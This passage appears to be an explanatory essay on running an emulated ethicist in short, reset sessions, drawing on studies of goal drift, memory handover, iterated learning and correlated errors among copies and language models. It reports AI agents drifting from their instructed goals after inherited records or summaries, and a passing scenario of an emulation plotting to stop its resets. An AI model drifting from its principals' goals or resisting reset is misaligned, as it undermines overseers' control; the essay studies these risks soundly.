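Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed a test in which an agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions give it one goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while emails and news stories push it towards another, such as profit. In some versions, the agent must pursue the rival goal for a while and then switch back. Most models were worse at switching back the longer they had pursued the rival goal. When the researchers replaced the time spent on the rival goal with meaningless text of the same length, drift fell sharply in most cases. They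 concluded that the agents were probably copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though they called part of the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and added a test resembling a handover. They scored drift from 0, when an agent had invested everything in line with its goal, to 1, when it had invested everything against it. Starting fresh, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0 for 30 steps, despite the pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the original instructions and the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and let them carry on for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift of their own, drifted further from the goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

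A fresh start therefore worked well in this test, but an inherited record undid much of the benefit for some models. A summary can also undo it. *GTAGym* (2026), which tests newer agents on tasks in a video game, describes a run in which the model Kimi K3 correctly identified its objective on a rooftop. After the software compressed the history, the model replaced that objective with a driving task, and it later dropped the original goal from its summary. Yet summaries also helped agents remember which approaches had failed, and organisers would want the ethicist's notes for the same reason.

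In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a method that resembles saved states. They took snapshots at points in long, real coding sessions, asked a copy of the conversation an unrelated question at each point, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same model the same question after meaningless text of equal length. They looked for changes of manner, such as whether a model that normally says it has no preferences would name a favourite programming language. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models moved away from their usual manner by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

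The change was often present at the earliest measurement and did not grow steadily afterwards. Summarising the history did not reliably remove it, but a short reminder of how the assistant should behave restored the usual behaviour in nearly every model tested. If human drift also came mostly in the first hours, forty-hour sessions would be too long to prevent it, and the organisers would do better to remind the ethicist of her starting views than to restart her more often.

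For notes about ethics, the nearest evidence comes from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Reading alone had smaller effects, the largest being a 27.2% shift in Grok 4's answers on political questions. All six models tested shifted less when they looked for material themselves than when they read a text the experimenters had chosen. That may be a reason to give the ethicist an archive to search instead of one long argument to read.

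All of this is weak evidence about human minds. A language model's internal connections do not change during a run. Everything it picks up is in the text in front of it, so deleting the text restores the model exactly, and passing the text on gives a successor all of it. An emulation's experiences would change her connections. A reset would undo those changes, and a successor would get only what her predecessor wrote down. The agents in the investment test had also received their goals shortly before, in a paragraph of instructions, whereas the ethicist would have held her values for decades. She might resist a bad note that a model would continue. But the note would be in her own style and use the examples she finds most convincing, and she has less reason to be suspicious of herself than of a stranger.

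A long chain of sessions could make this worse without any dishonesty. The scientist edits the notes in every session, so an idea survives only if she judges it worth keeping each time. Sound ideas should survive this, but so should ideas that are merely hard to resist, and after 200,000 rounds the notes might contain many of them. People who discussed the hourly design in 2011 had a more dramatic worry, that the scientist would come to dislike being reset and would leave her successor a plan to stop the resets.

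### Bad days and old snapshots

Suppose the organisers saved the ethicist a week after a close friend had died. In one long session her grief would fade, and her judgement of how good an ordinary life is would probably recover. Vaisey and Kiley's results suggest that most such disturbances are temporary in living people. Resets would bring the grief back at the start of all 219,000 sessions, so the error in her judgement would persist. Strictly, this is a bias shared by all the sessions, not drift. The organisers could save her on several different days and compare a few sessions from each, which would reveal a passing mood but not a gloominess that lasted all year.

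A saved person can also fall out of date. This hardly matters during the original deliberation, which takes only about one calendar year, but it matters if people keep consulting the same saved state for a century. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that most goals depend on other concepts, and that it is unclear what happens to the goals if the meaning of those concepts shifts. For example, many people might by then routinely split into copies and merge again. The ethicist's *w* applies to newly created people, but she has never had to consider whether a split creates a new person.

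She would have to learn how such people live before she could answer. That might take months without a reset, which would expose her to the drift that short sessions are supposed to prevent.

Meanwhile, the world may have changed partly because of her. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting a software agent's memory doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending money or deleting messages. Similarly, if a government has already acted on an early estimate of *w* and a million more people now exist, resetting the ethicist to her first morning won't remove them. Her briefing would have to include them, and the question of whether it was good to create them would now be about actual people rather than merely possible ones.

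## What understanding is lost when memory is erased?

Resetting the ethicist erases whatever she learned but did not write down. Her next self has to read her notes, which takes longer the more the sessions achieve.

### Catch-up time

Suppose each forty-hour session adds ten pages to the handover notes, and she reads a page in two minutes. The second session opens with twenty minutes of reading and the third with forty. After 120 sessions the notes run to 1,200 pages, and reading them would fill the entire next session. By then she has spent 2,380 of her 4,800 hours reading notes, which is almost half. At a thousand times human speed, all this would take under five hours of the organisers' time, and more than 99.9% of her thousand years would remain. At five minutes a page, which is more realistic for dense philosophy, reading the notes would fill a session after only 48 sessions.

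If each session lasts *L* hours and its notes add *r* hours of reading to every later session, reading the notes will take up a whole session after *L*/*r* sessions. By then she will have had roughly *L*²/(2*r*) hours for new thought. Doubling the session to eighty hours would give her four times as much, about 9,600 hours, if she still wrote only ten pages each time. If she wrote twenty, *r* would also double and she would gain only twice as much. Either way, her values would have twice as long to change before each reset, and a change that takes more than forty hours to set in would have time to affect her work.

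The organisers could instead cap the notes at sixty pages, which take two hours to read. That would leave thirty-eight hours of every session for new thought, however long the chain ran. But she would have to cut ten pages each session to make room for ten new ones. If she cut pages at random, old and new alike, a page would have a six in seven chance of surviving each session, and less than a 5% chance of surviving twenty. She would choose more carefully than that, but any bias in her judgement would affect every round of cuts.

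Another remedy is to divide the work by topic. Twenty groups of sessions could each have their own topic and sixty-page file, which would keep 1,200 pages in use without anyone reading more than sixty. But an insight in one file would help with another topic only if someone knew both. The same phrase might also come to mean different things in different files. "A good year" could mean a pleasant year in one and a year that the person is glad to have lived in another, and a mind that read only one file would not notice. Somebody also has to choose the topics and combine the results, and any drift in that person's values would affect every group.

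### Saving her again after she has learned

The fourth remedy is Shulman's method for long jobs, which is to save her again after she has learned the material. Suppose that after every 120 sessions she spends one session reading all 1,200 pages, and the organisers then save her. Later sessions start with her memory of the reading, and the notes start again from nothing. She still spends half of her time reading, but the chain no longer stalls. If they save her after every twelve sessions, she has 120 pages to read, which takes four hours, and about 95% of her time is free for new thought.

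The resets erase all her reading except what leads up to a new saved state. She reads each page once this way, whatever the interval, so this reading always totals about 72,000 hours over a thousand years.

| Sessions between saved states | Share of time for new thought | Saved states in a thousand years | Experience that no reset removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | About 1,800 | About 8 years |
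| 30 | 87% | About 7,200 | About 8 years |
| 12 | 95% | About 18,000 | About 8 years |

Saving her often could still change who she is, even though eight years is much less than a thousand and most people are still recognisably themselves after eight years. She would spend all of hers reading arguments about population ethics, written by someone who knows exactly what persuades her, and resets already protect her least against argument. Frequent saving also gives the organisers ten times as many saved states to test. If they miss a bad one, every later session starts from it.

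She would forget most of the 1,200 pages within months, like anyone else, although the table assumes that she remembers what she reads. By the tenth saved state, the earliest notes might survive only as a vague feeling that she had once dealt with some objection. That could be worse than having the notes, because a feeling is harder for the organisers to check than a written page. They would have to keep the old files and have her reread them now and then, which would add back some of the catch-up time.

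### What happens when sessions pass on only their conclusions

The shortest possible note gives only a conclusion. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of this kind in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). In iterated learning, each person learns from the output of the one before, as children learn a language from adults who learned it the same way. Griffiths and Kalish assumed that all the learners start with the same prior, meaning their degrees of confidence before they see any evidence. Each learner updates the prior by Bayes' rule on seeing the previous learner's output, adopts a view with a probability equal to her confidence in it, and produces an output of her own. They proved that, as the chain goes on, the probability that a learner holds a given view approaches the prior probability of that view, whatever the first learner knew.

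Suppose there are only two views about *w*, high and low, and the ethicist was 70% confident in the high view on the morning the organisers saved her. In each session she leaves one note naming a view, and the note matches her conclusion 80% of the time. When it doesn't, she may have written it in a hurry or changed her mind at the last minute. In the first session, she finds an excellent reason to adopt the low view.

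The second session receives a "low" note with probability 0.8. Her confidence in the high view is then

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37.

With probability 0.2 the note wrongly names the high view, and her confidence in it rises to

0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.90.

So the probability that she adopts the high view is 0.8 × 0.37 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 48%. If her predecessor had held the high view, it would be 80%. For the third session, the probability is a weighted average of these two cases, 0.48 × 0.80 + 0.52 × 0.48, or 63%. It rises to 68% for the fourth session and approaches 70% for later ones. Had the first session adopted the high view, the probabilities for the second, third and fourth sessions would have been 80%, 73% and 71%. After three handovers, the organisers could hardly tell which view the first session had adopted.

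This chain guards very well against drift, but it is useless as an inquiry because the organisers learn only what the ethicist was inclined to think when they saved her, which they could have found out in one session.

Resets satisfy one condition of this result better than any human population could, because every session starts with the same prior. The assumed rule for choosing a view is more doubtful. If the ethicist always adopted whichever view she found more likely, in this example she would follow the note every time, since a "low" note leaves her 63% confident in the low view. The chain would drift towards an even split and would reflect neither the discovery nor her prior. If her prior for the high view were 85%, she would still favour it after a "low" note, with 59% confidence, so every session after the first would adopt it. The discovery is lost in all these versions.

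People behave similarly. Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky ran chains in which each volunteer learned from the previous volunteer's guesses how one quantity depends on another. Most chains ended with a straight rising line, even when the first volunteer had studied random points.

The outcome changes if the sessions pass on the original evidence. Suppose the first session's reason was an observation that points to the right view 80% of the time, and every later session copies it word for word. Each reader then makes the same calculation and is 63% confident in the low view, whether in the second session or the two-hundredth. If ten sessions each add an independent observation of the same quality, and eight of the ten favour the low view, the odds in its favour are about 1,750 to 1, and her prior makes little difference.

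Moral philosophy has no observations quite like these, but examples and arguments can partly take their place. On her third day, the ethicist had only one line in her notes about why her first rule had failed, and she spent an hour reconstructing the reason. If she had recorded the evidence as well as the conclusion, in this case the example of people with eighty good years and two bad ones, she could have checked the failure in minutes. But evidence takes up more pages than conclusions, and every page adds to the catch-up time.

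### Ten minutes each

Living people have tried something like this. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment from late 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need some code. The first player received a puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, another player who had seen none of the work took over the document and the code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Each problem would have taken one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

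The players spent a total of about 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Ought, the organisation behind the experiment, studied whether people can do hard thinking in small separate pieces. One of its progress reports gives slightly different totals of 98 users and 281 turns. Each problem got an average of seven turns, or seventy minutes, which might have been enough for a good player working alone.

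Some chains did well. Players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings in three attempts, and after thirteen attempts at another they were within a hundred-millionth of the answer. The longest chain failed after 41 players and nearly seven hours of work. One line of its code contained a bug that nobody could find in ten minutes, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program. A participant later recalled spending whole turns reading ten-page documents. This participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that needed no knowledge of the rest, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

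Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone, and they made no rigorous comparison. The players differed a lot in skill, some could not have solved the problems however long they had, and most played too few turns to get better at handing over their work. Spending part of a turn preparing the next one, writing tests for finished pieces, and keeping a list of good next steps seemed to help. One reader suggested having one player in every few do nothing but tidy the notes.

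In its other experiments, Ought used a tree of questions, as in HCH, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Reading-comprehension questions from a school exam, which take one person five to ten minutes, took at least one to two hours when split up. After seven of these experiments, Ought judged the approach "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also found that the short time limits made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting the length of messages, for instance to 400 characters. That was a sensible way to make people divide up a task, but for the ethicist's organisers it conflicts with the iterated-learning result, because a 400-character message has room for a conclusion but hardly for the evidence.

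The ethicist has an advantage over the relay players because her sessions are 240 times as long as their turns and she would be reading her own writing. But a single player needed only two to nine turns' worth of time to solve one of their puzzles, while her question might take thousands of sessions. The relay therefore overstates how much short sessions would hinder her and understates how hard the handovers would be.

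Longer explanations do not always help the next person, either. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which chains of people tried to improve a tool, and people could do worse when they inherited a theory of how it worked. The researchers suspected that people with a theory stopped experimenting too soon. It might therefore be worth giving some of the ethicist's sessions the examples without her explanation.

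### Can many short lives add up to one deep thought?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than slow handovers. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) criticises Christiano's plan to build a capable AI out of many copies of a weaker one, which uses the same tree as HCH. It also includes Christiano's replies.

Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who live for a single day and consult one another, though none of them can see the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules so well that his replies look like a Chinese speaker's, but he does not share whatever understanding the system has.

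Yudkowsky then asked Christiano to imagine copies of a clever person who starts out knowing only arithmetic, could understand algebra by the end of a day, and is then terminated. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for someone to use it in a design. A copy who had the idea could not explain it to another before the day ended. The only way Yudkowsky could see for the copies to succeed was to carry out, step by step, a program much cleverer than themselves.

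That would also be a problem for their values. Yudkowsky argues that someone's good intentions affect only what she understands. If decent people each move a few symbols for a program that none of them can follow, they cannot tell whether it is doing good or harm, and their decency has no influence on the result. Over a chain of 10,000 sessions, the ethicist might similarly arrive at a *w* of 0.4 by steps that each looked right at the time. An ethicist who could not explain in any session why the answer was 0.4 would not really have endorsed it.

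Christiano called these difficulties legitimate and agreed with much of the description. He accepted that well-meaning copies could together carry out a process with bad aims, but he thought such aims came from particular kinds of optimisation, which a careful designer might avoid. On ability, he thought that people, "even humans who only have a short period of time", would eventually converge on good enough answers. He believed the disagreement was about whether thinking can be split into pieces, and suggested testing this on simple tasks where the two sides expected different results.

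The ethicist is better off than Yudkowsky's copies. Her saved state includes decades of education, so she starts with the equivalent of calculus, and she has forty hours instead of a day. Yudkowsky allowed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. His objection starts to apply to her when a new idea needs more than forty hours of preparation. If the best account of *w* depended on a concept that took six months to grasp, she would read about it in each session and only half understand it before the session ended.

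### Proofs by teams of AI agents

In 2026, teams of AI agents provided a much larger test than anyone had in 2018. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. When a long job outgrows the window, software drops or summarises the older material. The agent is then in a position a little like the ethicist's. It still has the general knowledge it acquired in training, just as she keeps her education.

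Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running one of the company's Claude models wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in eleven days. They wrote it in Lean, a language for stating proofs so exactly that software can verify them, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents also duplicated one another's work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from Columbia University's DAPLab.

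The attempt succeeded after the team moved to a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps the plan outside the agents. The platform stores every statement in a shared graph and links it to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent can look up which statements are ready to work on, take one, and prove it without knowing most of the others. Anthropic credits the graph with reducing the effects of "memory degradation".

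The agents wrote about six billion tokens, the units of text that a model produces. If there were fifty agents, that is an average of 120 million tokens each, and a window of one million tokens would hold less than 1% of that. So each agent could see only a small part of its own past at any time, but its earlier work was not lost. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, which prints extracts from the agents' reasoning, includes an update from an agent that had finished a step in two hours and sixteen minutes after a colleague had estimated weeks. The agent said this was mainly because a proof it had written on Friday already contained the hard part. It could build on its own work from days before, whether the proof was still in its window or it found the file again.

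Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second run with 1,000 agents, a shared database for tasks and notes, and no researcher directing them. It took 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first run, or about two million per agent. Each agent could have kept a much larger share of its own work in view, though that work was a tiny part of the whole. The proof was a seventh as long as the first. It is hard to say how much of that was due to memory, since the agents also ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof.

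The most direct figure for forgetting comes from a project at Tsinghua University. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the agent's longest continuous run lasted 9.17 days and that the software compressed its history hundreds of times, roughly once an hour if not more often. The system also kept a record of failed approaches so that the agent would not repeat them. By August 2026, the system had formalised four major theorems about finite groups.

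Those theorems are part of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages by around a hundred mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math formalised all of it in 24 days. People provided much of the continuity in that project. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents throughout, and the agents started with a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues publish in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Outside mathematics, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that a team of 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, over nearly 2,000 separate sessions. The compiler can compile the Linux kernel.

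These projects support Christiano on ability, since workers with a narrow view completed a very long and deep argument when something outside them kept track of how the parts fit together. But they didn't have to discover the argument from scratch. Wiles and others had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents followed a published version, and the model had learned a great deal of number theory in training. Anthropic contrasts the work with recent AI research on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. The group theory project did require some invention, because the published proofs departed from what Lean would accept in 34 noteworthy places, and in one of them Cureton and colleagues had to take a different route.

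The Fermat proof also gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry about understanding. About five hours after the agents had finished the part that depends on work by Barry Mazur, a human reviewer's remark prompted one of them to read back through it and work out which of Mazur's arguments they had actually used. Asked later to assess the finished proof, Claude described it as "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic reports that about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof's files repeat one from another file word for word, and that over 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. Still, the agent's rereading suggests that understanding can come afterwards, if somebody has the time to read the proof.

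### Moral arguments have no proof checker

Gaps in understanding did not make the Fermat proof less correct, because Lean checked each step. A lemma that Lean has accepted is as safe to use ten million lines later as on the day an agent proved it, so nobody needs to remember why it is true. When the ethicist reads in her notes that an objection fails, she can trust the claim or take the time to check it again. The relay players could at least test their answer on the website. There is no such test for a *w* of 0.4, and a mistake like the bug that survived 41 turns could survive 200,000 turns.

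Part of her work could be formalized in Lean. Philosophers have proved that certain plausible conditions on how to rank populations contradict one another, and agents could check those proofs or find new ones. She would then know for certain that she had to give up one of the conditions, but Lean could not determine which.

It also could not show her whether a formal condition means what she intended. Checking this is difficult even in mathematics. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Prove2Me*, note that Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended claim. They cite an audit that found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the intended claim. On their platform, people must therefore check the main theorem, the definitions and the milestones, one statement at a time, before the agents start.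 An ethicist who wanted to formalise "a good year" would have to settle most of the philosophical questions before she could write the definition.

The agents caught some mistakes in ways that the ethicist could copy. According to Anthropic's timeline, on the last day of the Fermat run one agent reviewed a lemma, argued that it was true and passed it. Another computed a particular case and found that the lemma was false, before anyone had tried to prove it. In her sessions, the ethicist could test each principle on new examples instead of rereading the argument for it. Her tests would be less conclusive than a counterexample to a lemma, because someone who dislikes what her principle implies in an example can always accept the implication.

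### Skill and experience

She may not be able to put some of what she learns into notes. Suppose that after a few months of work she has become good at noticing when a thought experiment misleads her. For example, she now catches herself when very large numbers stop her from picturing the people involved. She can write "be careful with very large numbers", but her next self will read the advice, agree with it, and still make the mistake, because the habit of catching it came from months of practice.

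Aristotle thought that ethics depended on this kind of learning more than mathematics did. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that young people can become good at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom, because it concerns particular situations and takes years of experience. If he was right, success in proving theorems is a poor guide to how well the ethicist would do with only forty hours of new experience at a time. She would at least keep whatever wisdom she had when the organisers saved her.

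The philosopher Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. Someone who understands why can explain the reasons and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills argues that a reliable witness can give someone the knowledge but usually not the understanding. The ethicist's notes are testimony from a witness she has good reason to trust. If she accepts their conclusion that *w* is above 0 without working through the reasons, she may know that it is true but be unable to say what follows when the people concerned would live only a week.

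Experience is harder to pass on to the next session than reasons are. She might spend a session with an emulated man, created the year before, who describes what it is like to learn that strangers once debated whether his life would count for anything. A transcript would preserve his words, but she might find them much less affecting when she read them in the next session. The organisers could record the whole meeting and let her live through it again, although that would take as long as the original. Philosophers also disagree about whether her reaction to him would be evidence about *w* or a distraction from it, so it is not obvious that she ought to have that reaction in every session.

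The organisers could measure some of these losses. Before a reset, they could let one copy of the ethicist keep her memories, give another only the notes, and set both the same unfamiliar problem. If the copy with memories consistently did better work, the notes would be leaving something out. People would have to judge the work, but they could do so without knowing which copy wrote it.

If she turned out to lack skill, better notes would not replace it, and the organisers would have to save her state after she had practised. Resets would then no longer erase the practice, just as they don't erase the reading. Practising for 160 hours in each of her thousand years would add about eighteen years of lasting experience to the eight she spent reading.

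## How much evidence does agreement among copies provide?

Suppose the organisers start a thousand copies of the ethicist, ask each about *w*, and get the same answer every time. Such agreement among a thousand strangers would be strong evidence, but among copies its strength depends on what differed between the runs.

### Exact repetition

Exact copies with identical inputs and no randomness all give the same reply, so once the organisers have seen the first reply, the other 999 provide no further evidence about *w*.

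Repeating a run exactly tests the equipment. If one of a thousand replies differs, a computer has made an error or somebody has tampered with a run. The organisers could also replay the afternoon when an emulated person changed her mind and record her simulated brain in more detail the second time.

To learn about the question itself, the organisers have to vary something, and they learn only about the effect of what they varied. Living neurons are noisy, so an emulation would probably use random numbers to imitate the noise. The organisers could give each copy different random numbers to find out whether her answer depends on the noise. If 990 of the thousand copies still put *w* above one half, the noise hardly matters. But those copies all read the same file on the same morning, and they would probably have agreed just as much if the file had been misleading.

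### Condorcet's theorem

The usual argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98%.

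Copies don't meet the independence condition, even when they are kept in separate rooms. Votes that don't influence one another can still be correlated, because the voters share evidence, concepts, or even a noisy courtroom. Two strangers on a jury share some of these causes, but two copies of the ethicist also have the same childhood, teachers and mood.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a later version of the theorem that allows for common causes. In this version, voters are usually more likely to be right than wrong, but misleading circumstances that they share sometimes make them more likely to be wrong. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that the circumstances are not misleading.

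For example, suppose the ethicist's education prepares her well for 70% of the yes-or-no questions in her field, and a copy gets these right 80% of the time. On the other 30%, her education misleads her and a copy is right only 20% of the time, so one copy is right 62% of the time overall. The majority of an unlimited number of copies would be right only 70% of the time, because it would always be right on the first kind of question and always wrong on the second.

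### Counting correlated opinions

A simple formula gives the number of independent opinions that would provide as much evidence as a group of copies. Suppose *n* copies each estimate *w*. Let *σ*² be the variance of one copy's error, which measures how widely the error scatters, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The value of *r* is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when every copy makes the same error.

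When the organisers add up the estimates, the *n* separate errors contribute *nσ*² to the variance of the total. Each error also varies together with the other *n* − 1, which contributes another *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*². Taking the average divides the variance by *n*², which leaves

*σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

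*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As the organisers add copies, *m* approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose the organisers start with no opinion, and a hundred copies who are each right 60% of the time all report that *w* is above one half. If their errors were independent, the odds in favour would be about 400 million billion to one. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the copies count as about two independent votes, and the odds are roughly 2.25 to one, a probability of about 69%.

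The second figure is only a rough guide, because the formula measures how much an average or a vote share varies, not how often it is right. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the formula by the same matching of variances. It also proves that a large enough majority still approaches certainty, though more slowly because of the correlation, if the shared influences never make a voter more likely to be wrong than right. The earlier example has a ceiling of 70% because the ethicist is usually wrong on some questions, and the organisers don't know which ones.

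The correlation between copies' errors also depends on the kind of mistake. Accidents such as spilled coffee, which QACI's thousand copies guard against, happen to each copy almost independently, so a vote corrects for them very well. If a sentence in the file is ambiguous, many copies will misread it the same way because they share reading habits. An assumption from the emulated person's childhood affects nearly all of them.

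### Shared bias is invisible from inside

The organisers cannot work out *r* from the copies' answers alone. Suppose the correct *w* is 0.3, the ethicist's upbringing adds 0.2 to every copy's estimate, and random influences typically move each estimate up or down by 0.1. The average of a thousand copies' estimates will be close to 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.003. The organisers might conclude that *w* almost certainly lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Running a million copies would narrow the range further without moving it closer to 0.3.

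A vote does no better. About 84% of the copies would put *w* above 0.4, so any large majority would get that question wrong.

The organisers could estimate how much error the copies share by asking them questions with known answers and counting how often two copies who are both wrong make the same mistake. This would give a definite figure, but it might not apply to ethical questions. An emulation of a different person could reveal a bias about *w* itself, but a disagreement would not show which person is biased.

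### Asking one person twice

Nobody can copy a living person, but psychologists have asked people the same question twice. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked volunteers eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess at each question, immediately in one group and three weeks later in another. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone.

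Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with 471 students who guessed again immediately and 140 who waited three weeks. They fixed their methods publicly in advance. The table gives the mean squared error, which is lower for more accurate guesses.

| Study | Time between guesses | First guess | Average of both guesses | Reduction in error |
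|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 508 | 8% |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 542 | 447 | 18% |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 541 | 8% |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 517 | 467 | 10% |

Averaging still helped, but waiting added practically no further benefit, at least when measured against the first guess, where the gains were 48 and 50 points.

In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed almost 1.2 million guesses from three years of a competition at a Dutch casino chain, where visitors guessed how many objects were in a giant champagne glass. When people entered two guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the error by 16–18%. When the guesses were several weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and averaging reduced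 the error by about 30%. The delay may not explain all of the difference, because players chose when to guess again and could talk to one another between guesses.

The study also separated each person's lasting bias from the random noise in their guesses, and found that the bias had about twice the variance of the noise. The errors of two guesses by one person, measured against the average of the whole crowd, therefore have a correlation of about two thirds, so the formula limits the effective number to 1.5. Van Dolder and van den Assem reached the same figure using a different method. After removing the effects of learning, they estimated that an endless series of guesses from one person would be about as good as the average of one and a half people.

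If the ethicist's judgements of *w* were like guesses of how many casino chips are in a champagne glass, a thousand copies of her would be worth 1.5 opinions. Five hundred copies of her and five hundred of an unrelated philosopher would be worth three, and a hundred copies each of ten philosophers would be worth fifteen. So the organisers would gain far more by emulating a second person than by running more copies of the first. But adding people would not remove a bias that everyone shares. In 2015, for example, the glass held 22,186 chips, but the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278.

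It is hard to tell whether copies' answers would be more or less alike than one person's repeated guesses. A copy has no memory of an earlier answer to influence her, whereas Vul and Pashler's volunteers knew that their second guess had to differ from the first. But a person's mood and what is on her mind also change over a three-week gap between guesses, while copies from one saved state share both. The organisers could imitate the delay by using saved states from different weeks.

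### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers can run a language model as often as they like, and have measured how often models are wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families a thousand pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human readers had chosen counted as correct.

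The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. More complex ways of combining the votes made little difference. By the same measure, ten human readers counted as four to six votes.

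These were different models from competing companies. A single model that answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its wording, is closer to a set of copies. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, asked two Qwen3 models each problem eight times, with step-by-step reasoning switched on and then off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall benefit of voting changed little. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that leading models taking the entrance exam for American law schools typically repeated their few mistakes in all five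 attempts, so a vote could not correct them.

More capable models do not seem to be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when their designs and makers differed. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

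If the ethicist resembles language models in this way, choosing a well-rested and well-read saved state would reduce her mistakes, but her copies would be more likely to share any that remained. She may differ from language models, though, because they learn from overlapping collections of text, and the casino guesses suggest that people give noisier answers than a model does on an exam.

### Averaging figures and voting on principles

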